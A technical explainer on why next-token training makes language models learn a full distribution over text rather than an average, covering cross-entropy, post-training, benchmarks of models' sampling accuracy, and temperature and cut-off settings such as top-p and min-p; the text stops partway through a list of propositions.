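# How language models learn a distribution over text, and how context and post-training steer what they sample

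## Why a language model learns a distribution and not an average

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Developers train a neural network on very large amounts of human writing, adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. To produce text, software picks one token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

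In training, a language model learns a probability distribution, in effect a list of all possible continuations with a probability attached to each. The list includes clumsy, fine, common and rare continuations, and each answer is a single draw from it. Much public discussion assumes instead that a model blends everything in its training data into one middling text. The difference matters in practice for steering a model, because a rare and excellent continuation in the distribution can still be sampled, whereas averaging would have destroyed it.

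### From next tokens to whole texts

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the opening "The food was" as an example. A model might place high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". Suppose it gives "delicious" 0.7. Suppose further that after "The food was delicious" it gives "but" 0.1, and that after "but" it gives "expensive" 0.3. The probability of the whole continuation "delicious but expensive" is then the product, 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.021. For a text of any length the rule is the same:

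p(text) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

Each token's probability depends on the tokens already chosen, so each choice constrains the ones that follow. If half of all writers give a distance as "20 miles" and the other half as "80 kilometres", a model with the right probabilities never produces "20 kilometres", because after "20" the probability of "miles" is 1.

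The product rule also works in reverse, so the probabilities of whole texts determine the probabilities of each next token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) concludes from this that, apart from the computation required, getting better at predicting the next token and getting better at modeling whole documents are the same task.

### Where the training loss is smallest

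The training loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. At each position in the training text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises without limit as the probability approaches 0. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms or bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The average loss over all the text is the cross-entropy.

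Suppose 70% of people who write "The food was" continue with "delicious", 20% with "expensive" and 10% with "bland". A model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.36 nats when the next word is "delicious", 1.61 when it is "expensive" and 2.30 when it is "bland". Weighted by frequency, its average loss is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. A model that instead gives "delicious" a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each has a loss of only 0.02 nats 70% of the time, but 4.61 the other 30%, so its average is 1.40. A model that gives all three words equal probability averages 1.10, which is also worse than matching the frequencies.

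| Probabilities given to "delicious", "expensive", "bland" | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (the true frequencies) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 1.00, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite |

That the true frequencies win is no accident of these numbers. Write p for the distribution of the data and q for that of the model. The loss then splits into two parts:

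cross-entropy of p and q = entropy of p + KL divergence of q from p

Entropy is the average of −log p(x) over the data and measures how spread out the distribution is. It is 0 when only one outcome can occur and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, also over the data, of log [p(x)/q(x)] and measures how far the model is from the data. Adding the two cancels the log p(x) terms and leaves the average of −log q(x), which is the training loss.

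Training cannot change the first part, which depends only on the data. The second part, the KL divergence, is never negative because ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p shows that the average of ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most the sum of the q(x) minus the sum of the p(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The KL divergence is that average with its sign reversed, so it is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when q and p agree on every outcome. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model's probabilities equal those of the data.

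Always favouring the banal continuation is a poor strategy for next-token training. Like the 0.98 bettor above, a model that did so would incur a large loss whenever a writer chose another word. So a reader was wrong to claim, in a comment at The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter, that "producing average (banal) answers is the best strategy to minimize the objective function".

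### How much of the loss is the writers' own variety

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy term in a model's loss to the many choices a human writer has at each word. No model can get its loss below this entropy. To tell how much of the loss on a particular word comes from the writer's freedom of choice and how much from the model's errors, researchers would have to ask people what they would have written.

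*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives a rough estimate of the entropy of a set of texts, using the lowest average loss that any of its models reached on them, about 0.71 bits per byte. This is an upper bound, since even the best model's loss is somewhat higher than the entropy. On this estimate, a typical sentence of 100 bytes carries about 71 bits, so its probability is around 1 in 2 × 10²¹, even given everything before it. Nearly every sentence people write is therefore improbable, and a model that could produce only the likeliest sentence would miss almost all of them.

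The argument so far concerns the lowest point of the loss, which no real model reaches. Cao and Vempala consider models that only get close. They use a test, called a distinguisher, that looks at a window of k tokens and returns 1 or 0, for instance according to whether the grammar is correct. If the test's average result on the model's text differs from its average on human text by a margin a, then a modified model exists whose loss per token is lower by at least a²/4k. With windows of ten tokens and a margin of 0.2, that is 0.001 nats. So if a modest increase in the model's size no longer lowers the loss by even that much, no test of bounded size can tell the two kinds of text apart by that margin, including tests nobody has identified. Such a model, though trained only to predict the next token, must therefore get grammar, arithmetic and anything else a small test could check about as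 right as the training texts do.

The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. It also allows those networks an enormous amount of computing time, which Cao and Vempala think is unavoidable for some kinds of text. For example, a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" has only one correct ending, but for large enough numbers a model that works token by token will fail to find it. A program could easily write such documents by picking the primes first and then multiplying them, so their distribution is well defined even though the model can't learn it.

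An imperfect model also tends to spread its probability too widely, because of the order in which the KL divergence takes its two distributions. The training loss averages over the data, so regions where the data are very rare contribute little to it, as *Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator* (2018) points out. If a model gives 5% of its probability to gibberish that no writer would produce and shrinks everything else in proportion, its loss rises by only 0.05 nats. If it instead gives a probability of 0.0001 to something that writers do 5% of the time, the loss rises by 0.26 nats, about five times as much. Next-token training therefore penalizes a model much more for leaving out text that people write than for including text that they don't.

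The KL divergence has a different value when it is taken in the opposite order, averaging over the model's own outputs. For the 0.98 bettor, it is 0.28 nats instead of the 0.59 from the training order, because words to which the model assigns little probability count for little in the average. The 2018 paper proposed adding this reverse divergence in a second round of training to correct for the rubbish. The order a training method uses has a large effect on how much variety remains in the model's outputs.

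### Mean, mode and sample

A "typical" output can refer to a mean, a mode or a sample. If half of all writers answer a question with 20 and half answer with 80, the mean of the answers is 50. The mode is the most probable answer, and here 20 and 80 tie. A sample is one draw from the distribution of answers, which is 20 half the time and 80 the other half.

Suppose half the answers in the training data are "20" and half are "80". A language model trained on them gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it gave "50" a probability of 0.98 and each real answer 0.01, its loss would be 4.61 nats. Cross-entropy treats "50" as a different token that nobody wrote, and its position between 20 and 80 on the number line has no effect on the loss. Some other losses, such as squared error, do produce means. A program trained to return one number with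 the least squared error would return 50, for an error of 900 every time, because returning 20 or 80 would give an error of 3,600 half the time, or 1,800 on average. The intuition that statistical learning averages things is sound for squared error, but language models are trained with cross-entropy.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish between using a language model to estimate a distribution and using it to return a single best response. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right in 70% of cases, while guessing heads at random 70% of the time is right in only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Taking the mode works better for a question with one correct answer, and sampling works better for continuing a story in original ways. The same trained model can do both, because we choose between them after training.

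With long texts, the mode is also harder to find, because picking the most likely token at every step may not produce the most likely text. For example, suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has ten equally likely endings while B has only one. Picking A first leads to a text with probability 0.06, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

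Wagner and Abend warn that the distribution is over what people write, which can differ from how things are in the world. They cite earlier work which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

### In what sense the output is an average

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known statement of the opposite view when he argued in *The New Yorker* that language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". The actor Ben Affleck, quoted in TechRadar's *I can't stand what it writes*, said a chatbot's writing is bad because "by its nature it goes to the mean, to the average". Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, calls the effect "regression to the mediocre" and attributes it to software built to give the most common or most likely response. That response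 is the mode rather than the mean, though people usually treat the two complaints as the same.

*Why your AI outputs feel "average"*, an essay on the Still Water blog, defends Chiang with a technical argument. It describes words as points in a mathematical space, where words that occur together lie close together. According to the essay, a model answers a question by taking a weighted sum of the points the question picks out and choosing the word nearest to the result. If several words are near that point, the model picks one of them at random. The essay argues that a weighted sum is equivalent to an average, so language models are averaging machines.

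Transformers do compute weighted averages of vectors at many points, but those vectors represent the words of the passage at hand, not what different writers would have said next. Averaging them is a step toward computing a list of probabilities. The idea that training places words by their co-occurrence also describes older methods better than it describes next-token prediction. The geometry of the output vectors could cause trouble in one case, where the vector for "50" lies exactly halfway between those for "20" and "80". A model that scored 20 and 80 equally would then have to give 50 the same score, and each would get a third of the probability. If the next token were always 20 or 80, the loss would be 1.10 nats where 0.69 is possible, so training tends to move the vectors out of that arrangement.

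Chiang's sentence holds in a narrower sense. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers training data from several experts, each equally likely to have supplied any given answer. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. This is an average over writers, as Chiang says, but it is an average of their probabilities. If one expert always writes answers that merit 9 out of 10 and another always writes answers that merit 3, the model's answers will merit 6 on average, but about half will be 9s and half will be 3s. The paper shows that such a model, sampled from its unmodified probabilities, can never do better on average than its best expert. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, makes likely tokens even more likely and can let it do so.

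So the critics have a point about average quality but are wrong about what each text is like. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the second objection in a reply to Chiang, which a member of the forum Tildes quoted in a thread on *Why AI isn't going to make art*. Gwern wrote that nothing lies halfway between the letters "a" and "b", so sampling has to pick one and stick with it. A model can still produce middling texts, because people write compromises and hedged estimates, and it will produce these about as often as people do. Gwern's larger point was that models trained only to predict the next token are often bizarre or funny, and that the blandness Chiang noticed comes from what companies do to them afterwards.

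### What happens after next-token training

Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot uses a model that has gone through further stages, known together as post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a smaller set of chosen example answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the model still learns to match a distribution, now that of the chosen answers. Preference tuning instead uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model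 on the pairs of answers without a second model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the language model produces answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check, such as comparison with a known solution.

The cross-entropy argument for why a model's outputs stay varied no longer applies once the model is trained to maximize a reward. Wagner and Abend note that a model maximizes a reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Developers commonly limit this with a penalty, usually a KL divergence, for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was when this training began.

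Some evidence from finished writing also counts against the idea that a language model learns an average. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared how the meaning of essays changes when people revise them and when language models do. The human revisions made small changes in varied directions, while the models' revisions made large changes, strongly aligned in a common direction, that moved the essays into a region where there were no human essays. If the models had been pulling essays towards the average of human writing, essays on opposite sides of that average would have moved in opposite directions.

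## Testing whether a model's samples follow the right distribution

To test whether a model's samples follow the right distribution, a tester must first decide which distribution is right. A model with the lowest possible training loss would exactly reproduce the distribution of its training text. Real models only come close, and many users want something else from them, such as a correct answer or a fair coin toss.

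### Three meanings of a model's probabilities

Wagner and Abend separate three distributions that a model's output probabilities might be meant to match. They illustrate the differences with another coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

Completion probabilities match what people write. After "I tossed the coin and it landed on", the right probability for "heads" is the share of writers who would write "heads" next. That share need not be 70%, because people may write about heads more often than tails regardless of the coin's odds. Wagner and Abend cite work which found that models favour heads even when the prompt specifies a fair coin.

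Response probabilities are meant for a user who wants the best single answer, such as a guess at the next coin toss. If heads is more likely, the model should answer "heads" with probability 1, even though it isn't certain of the result. Similarly, a model asked when someone was born should always give the most likely date, even if that date has only a 60% chance of being right, and express its doubt in words ("I think", "I'm not sure"). Wagner and Abend therefore object to studies that treat the probability of generating an answer as the model's confidence in it and then call the model badly calibrated.

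Event probabilities are the real odds, here 70%. The most direct way to get them is to ask the model to state them as a number. The model's samples would also match the odds if it wrote as someone who watches each toss and reports the result faithfully. A user who describes a coin and asks the model to toss it wants such samples.

So a model could be right to produce "heads" 80%, 100% or 70% of the time, depending on the request. Wagner and Abend also give a grammatical example. When a model continues the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", its probability of "are" should match how often writers use that word there. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" nearly every time. A difference between these two probabilities doesn't mean the model is wrong.

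### How a sampling test works

A tester picks a target with known probabilities, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The tester sends the same request N times, each in a fresh context, because a model with its earlier answers in context can adjust to them. The tester then compares the frequencies of the answers with the target probabilities and checks whether chance could explain any difference.

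Suppose a model is asked 100 times for a random number from 1 to 10, with each number meant to be equally likely. It answers "7" 46 times and each other number 6 times. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the running totals of the target and the model's answers. Here that gap is 0.24, because the target puts 60% of answers at 6 or lower and the model puts only 36% there. Sampling from the target would produce a gap that large in at most about 2 out of 100,000 sets of 100 answers, so the tester can reject the hypothesis that the model's answers came from the target.

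The test can detect smaller gaps when it uses more answers. If the tester rejects a model only when chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 sets, the gap has to exceed about 0.48 with 20 answers, 0.22 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. A model can therefore pass at 100 answers while misplacing a fifth of its probability. The test is even weaker for rare outcomes. A perfect sampler will miss an outcome with a probability of 1% in 37% of sets of 100 answers, so a missing outcome is little evidence that the model's distribution is wrong.

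### Distributions learned from training data

Completion probabilities are hard to check in a natural language because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues instead used a language with known probabilities, the numbers from zero to two million written out in English words. They trained small transformers of about 6.3 million parameters from scratch on samples a tenth the size of the language, drawn from various distributions, and compared the models' probabilities for numbers with the true ones.

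The models learned several of the distributions well. When all numbers were equally likely, the KL divergence, computed in the same direction as in the training loss, fell from 0.23 early in training to 0.004 at the end. For a distribution that rose steadily from zero to two million, it fell from 0.39 to 0.03. For one that rose and fell in a wave every ten numbers, it fell from 0.43 to 0.007. But when the wave repeated every three numbers, the divergence rose from 0.69 to 0.73, and the model treated all numbers as about equally likely. The last word of a number shows where it lies in a wave of ten, but nothing in the words "twenty seven" marks a multiple of three, so a model would have to compute the remainder after dividing by three, which these models did not learn to do.

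A fifth distribution had nearly all its probability within 3,000 of one million. The plotted curves matched closely, but the measured KL divergence was 24.9 at the end. Ranga and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of KL divergence to probabilities near zero. Their estimate also averages half the square of the log-ratio between the two distributions, which approximates the KL divergence only when the distributions are close. The 24.9 is therefore weak evidence about how well the model learned the tails.

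The models made a clearer error in some rare outputs, giving too much probability to short numbers that also occur inside longer ones, above all to "one". Training may fail to remove this error because it barely raises the loss. About 55% of the numbers in the language begin with "one", including everything from one million to 1,999,999, but only "one" itself ends there. When all numbers are equally likely, the model should give the end of the text a probability of about 1 in 1.1 million after "one". If it gives 1 in 100,000 instead, "one" comes out eleven times too often, but the average loss rises by only about four millionths of a nat.

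Ranga and colleagues suspect that large models trained on natural text have a similar bias. They connect it to the preference for heads in coin tosses, since the word "heads" is more common than "tails" in training data. They also cite Ilia and Aziz, who found in 2024 that language models' next-word probabilities agreed poorly with people's. Neither result shows how accurately today's large models learn rare sentences. Measuring that would require the true probabilities of rare sentences, or enough human continuations of the same passage to estimate them.

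### Distributions requested in a prompt

Requested distributions are easier to test, because the tester sets the odds. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) wrote or generated 448 test problems for *UNPREDICTABENCH*. Some name a distribution, such as a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events) with an average of 18. In others, the model must give a possible number of failures among, for example, six components that each fail with a small stated probability. Other problems give the model a short program with a random output or a short list to shuffle randomly.

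For each problem, the researchers sent a model 100 separate requests at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. They compared the answers with 10,000 true samples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and rejected the answers only if a gap at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sets. The score, KS@100, is the percentage of problems on which the test did not reject the model, and an ordinary random number generator scores 100.

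| Model | 2 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9 | 77.2 | 51.9 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 74.2 | 42.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 87.0 | 58.6 | 34.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 63.0 | 30.8 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |

No model passed 40% at 100 answers under these conditions, although the test is lenient. The first column shows that nearly every model gives plausible answers one or two at a time, so a user might never notice the bias, which only appears over many requests. Size and general ability predicted the score poorly. Qwen3.5 2B, with about two billion parameters, did better than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling problem, even though the test checked only which item the model put first.

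Abaskohi and colleagues describe some models that repeat one or a few reasonable values and others that spread their answers over the wrong range. OLMo-3 7B put almost all its answers to a Poisson problem near zero, although the true distribution extends well past 20. Variety alone does not help models that spread their answers over the wrong range. Llama-3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of seven models on NoveltyBench, a separate test of variety, but it passed under 3% of Abaskohi and colleagues' problems.

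The errors come from the model's probabilities, not from the software that picks tokens. For Llama-3.2 1B, Abaskohi and colleagues computed the probability of each possible answer from the network's outputs and found that the samples followed those probabilities closely. Temperature changes the probabilities, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduced Nemotron's score on the text and code problems from 34% to 5%. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by zero to four percentage points.

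### Single answers and lists

Asking for ten values per request instead of one raised Nemotron's KS@100 from about 35% to 52% on the text and code problems, while asking for 35 gave 41%. So the 40% ceiling applies to single answers, and the best model can exceed it when its earlier answers are in the context. However, a list can have the right frequencies and still be far from random.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested both settings on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, comparing the base model with four post-trained versions. They collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for one random integer from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly preferred 7, as people do, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from equal frequencies as the base models' answers. The 70-billion-parameter models,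 including the base model, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

When West and Potts asked for ten integers at once, all models came closer to equal frequencies, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four post-trained versions came closer than the base model. But the post-trained models did so partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about 1 list in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats in the post-trained models' lists was zero, while in the base models' lists it was three, as expected from random draws.

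In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities behind each item in such lists. They gave eight models a distribution, for example 70% for the number 2 and 10% each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked for a list of several hundred numbers that followed it. In what they call E-models (for exploratory), which include GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the probabilities stay fairly close to the target at every step. D-models (for deterministic), which include Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, give nearly all the probability to one number at each step. That number changes along the list, so the overall frequencies still roughly match the target.

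With the 70% target, the average error per number at each step was 0.179 for D-models and 0.101 for E-models. In the finished lists, it was 0.113 for D-models and 0.082 for E-models. With a nearly flat target over nine numbers, D-models again had the larger error at each step (0.173 against 0.095), but their finished lists were slightly more accurate (0.024 against 0.031). Both kinds of model tended to overuse the number with the highest target probability.

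A tester who looks only at the frequencies in a list would therefore miss the difference between the two kinds of model. A fresh context has no earlier numbers to change which one the model favours, so a D-model would probably give the same number almost every time. How D-models get their frequencies right is unclear. Gu and colleagues tested whether a model raises the probability of a number that has appeared too rarely so far, and found almost no correlation between the shortfall and the change in probability at the next step. That rules out only one form of compensation, because a model could set each probability directly from the current shortfall without producing such a correlation. The eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the division may not fit newer ones.

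### Games and poems

In some games, a predictable player loses. West and Potts had the Llama models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat the model's most likely move. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. In a version of hide and seek, a similar program searched the hiding place the model was most likely to pick. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

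| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Tulu is an openly documented set of post-training methods, and Llama-Instruct is Meta's post-trained version of Llama. In rock-paper-scissors, the base model usually gave its most likely move a probability near 0.5, while a perfect player would give each move a probability of 1/3. Llama-Instruct sometimes gave one move a probability close to 1. All the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. An opponent who could not read the model's probabilities would exploit it less, so the scores measure how predictable the models are, not how badly they would do against people.

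West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four everyday topics. For each topic, three 70-billion-parameter models wrote five four-line poems each, and people compared the poems in pairs, making 720 comparisons across the contests. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, the most preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Its poems usually ranked in the lower half for preference. Across the poems, originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest positive one (0.34). With only four topics and fifteen poems on each, these results are suggestive at best. Originality also has no known target distribution, so the contests show that readers found the base model's best poems less familiar, but not that it samples poems correctly.

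### Simulating groups of people

Researchers increasingly want to use language models in place of survey respondents, which requires the models to match the distribution of answers in a population. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 human datasets, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and tested how well 45 models predicted the share of people who chose each answer.

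Hu and colleagues score a prediction by how much closer it is to the human answers than an even split. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a prediction of 80% and 20% is half as far off as an even split, so it scores 50. A prediction that everyone chooses A is further off than an even split, so it scores −50. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8 out of 100, and nine models scored below zero. Extra reasoning made little difference. Models did worse when asked about a particular group instead of the whole population. The largest drop was 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were.

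Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the questions that divided people most evenly. But the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the measurement method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities and asked the post-trained models to state percentages. They asked for percentages because these predicted people's answers much better than the post-trained models' token probabilities did. The post-trained models' scores therefore measure how well they can describe a population. The same models could give much less varied answers if someone used them as simulated respondents, one answer at a time.

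### Holding a distribution and sampling from it

A model's samples may be wrong because no prompt can make the network output the right probabilities. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) looked for such limits in *Distribution Prompting*. They made up target distributions over a model's entire vocabulary and used optimization to search for the prompt that brought the model's next-token probabilities closest to each target. In their strongest version, the search could adjust the numbers that the network receives in place of words, so the prompt did not have to consist of words.

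Targets with very low or very high entropy were easy to reach, and targets in between were the hardest. The pattern held for GPT-2, Falcon-7B, two Llama models and networks with random parameters, so training did not cause it. It probably arises because the network computes all token scores from a single vector that has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot set tens of thousands of probabilities independently.

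This limit probably has little to do with failed coin tosses. Wang and colleagues found that targets of moderate entropy were easier to reach when a few tokens were far more likely than the rest. A random choice among eleven integers fits that description, since eleven tokens are likely and the rest of the vocabulary is unlikely. Distributions produced by language models were also easier to reach, even when they came from a different model.

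Models often have the information they need but still fail to sample from the right distribution. When Qwen3.5-35B reasoned before answering, it passed 17% of the text and code problems in UnpredictaBench with 20 answers per problem, because it kept giving the same final number. The pass rate rose to 47% when Abaskohi and colleagues replaced its final answers with the numbers it had considered in its reasoning. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models could state the correct mixed strategy for rock-paper-scissors but still made biased moves.

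In other cases the distribution itself is missing or wrong, as with the wave of period three or the Poisson answers near zero, and changing how the samples are drawn won't fix it. A tester can distinguish this from a sampling failure by also asking the model to state the probabilities. If they are right, an ordinary random number generator can draw the samples. A model can also draw them itself if it is given random numbers. Abaskohi and colleagues cite work by Xiangming Gu and colleagues in which leading models turned random numbers in the prompt into samples from a stated distribution, although they could not sample from it reliably on their own.

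## Setting the temperature and the cut-off

A user who wants better or more varied answers can adjust how the software draws tokens without changing the network. Before each draw, the temperature setting sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, and the cut-off discards the least likely tokens. Most programs for running language models offer both settings.

### The temperature formula

For each token in its vocabulary, the network computes a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. To apply a temperature T, the software first divides every logit by T. This has the same effect as raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

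probability at temperature T = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the software raises each probability to the power of 2, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At temperature 2 the software takes square roots instead, and dividing those by their sum gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

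| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| Very high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, so the most likely token stays the most likely, or ties with the others, however high the setting.

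Temperature also works on one token at a time. In the earlier example of texts that start with A or B, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.69, whereas sharpening the probabilities of whole texts would favour B.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Next-token training leaves some probability on tokens that no writer would use, and the chance of sampling at least one of them grows with the length of the answer. If such tokens get 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token answer avoids them all only 13% of the time, compared with 82% if they get 0.1%. A cut-off removes the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

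Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens. With k = 2, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.75 it keeps the same two tokens, because 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.5 the threshold is 0.25, so it keeps the same two tokens again. Common settings, such as top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1, would keep all three tokens here. In practice they mostly remove very unlikely tokens.

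The rules differ most at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, and the tokens outside the top six rise from about 0.1% in total to 46%. Top-p leaves about 40% on those tokens. Min-p removes them and leaves "light" with 81% and "sunlight" with 19%. After "The battle that ensued", where the model is less certain, min-p keeps many more options, including "was", "lasted" and "left".

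Two programs with identical settings can also sample from different distributions if one applies the temperature before the cut-off and the other applies it after. If the software applies temperature 2 first, the third token in the example above rises to 0.26, which is more than half of the top token's 0.42, so min-p at 0.5 keeps it. If the software cuts first, it removes the third token, and the other two end up at 0.56 and 0.44. Top-k gives the same result in either order.

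### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at temperature 1.5. At temperature 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead (36.1% against 35.2%), and both scores were far better than any at higher temperatures. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p 0.5% at temperature 3. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the min-p result may show only that the model still named an option.

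In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found that the original human study of min-p had left out a third of its ratings, those for sampling with no cut-off. They then compared min-p with top-p and with no cut-off, on quality and variety, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, but after a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality against no cut-off at temperature 3. In a second human study, which Nguyen and colleagues ran in response, min-p led mainly at settings where it was rated lower than at other settings.

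Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and a post-trained version, at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each cut-off rule, min-p did about as well as the others. With a different prompt format, it did better than the others on 2 of 12 models.

In a later version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues maintain that the second human study supports them, and they cite replications by outsiders, including the developers of another cut-off rule. They also measured both accuracy and the variety of correct answers on GSM8K, using 20 settings for each rule, and found that min-p gave better combinations of the two than top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues measured only accuracy in their sweep, so their results don't settle that comparison. The choice of rule still seems to matter little at ordinary temperatures, but min-p is clearly useful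 to someone who has already decided on a high temperature.

### How a low temperature can beat every writer

Suppose three chess players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A model that learns from equal numbers of their games gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At temperature 1, it plays as well as any one of them. It finds the best move 57% of the time at temperature 0.5, 84% at 0.25, and always at 0. Lowering the temperature of a model trained on just one player would make it play worse, because that player's most likely move is the mistake.

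Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model does better than the best of the experts it learned from. Their theory assumes unlimited training data, a model that fits the data perfectly, and experts who are equally likely to have answered any given question. A reward measures how good each answer is. They prove four main propositions:

1. At temperature 1 the model cannot beat its best expert, as noted earlier, because its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards.
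2. The model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, it does so when it always gives its likeliest answer. As the temperature approaches 0, the model's average reward approaches the reward for those likeliest answers.
3. A model of a single expert can beat that expert if the expert's errors are random. Suppose there are 30 possible moves and the expert picks one blindly 90% of the time and plays the best move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and every other move has 0.03, so the model's favourite is always right.
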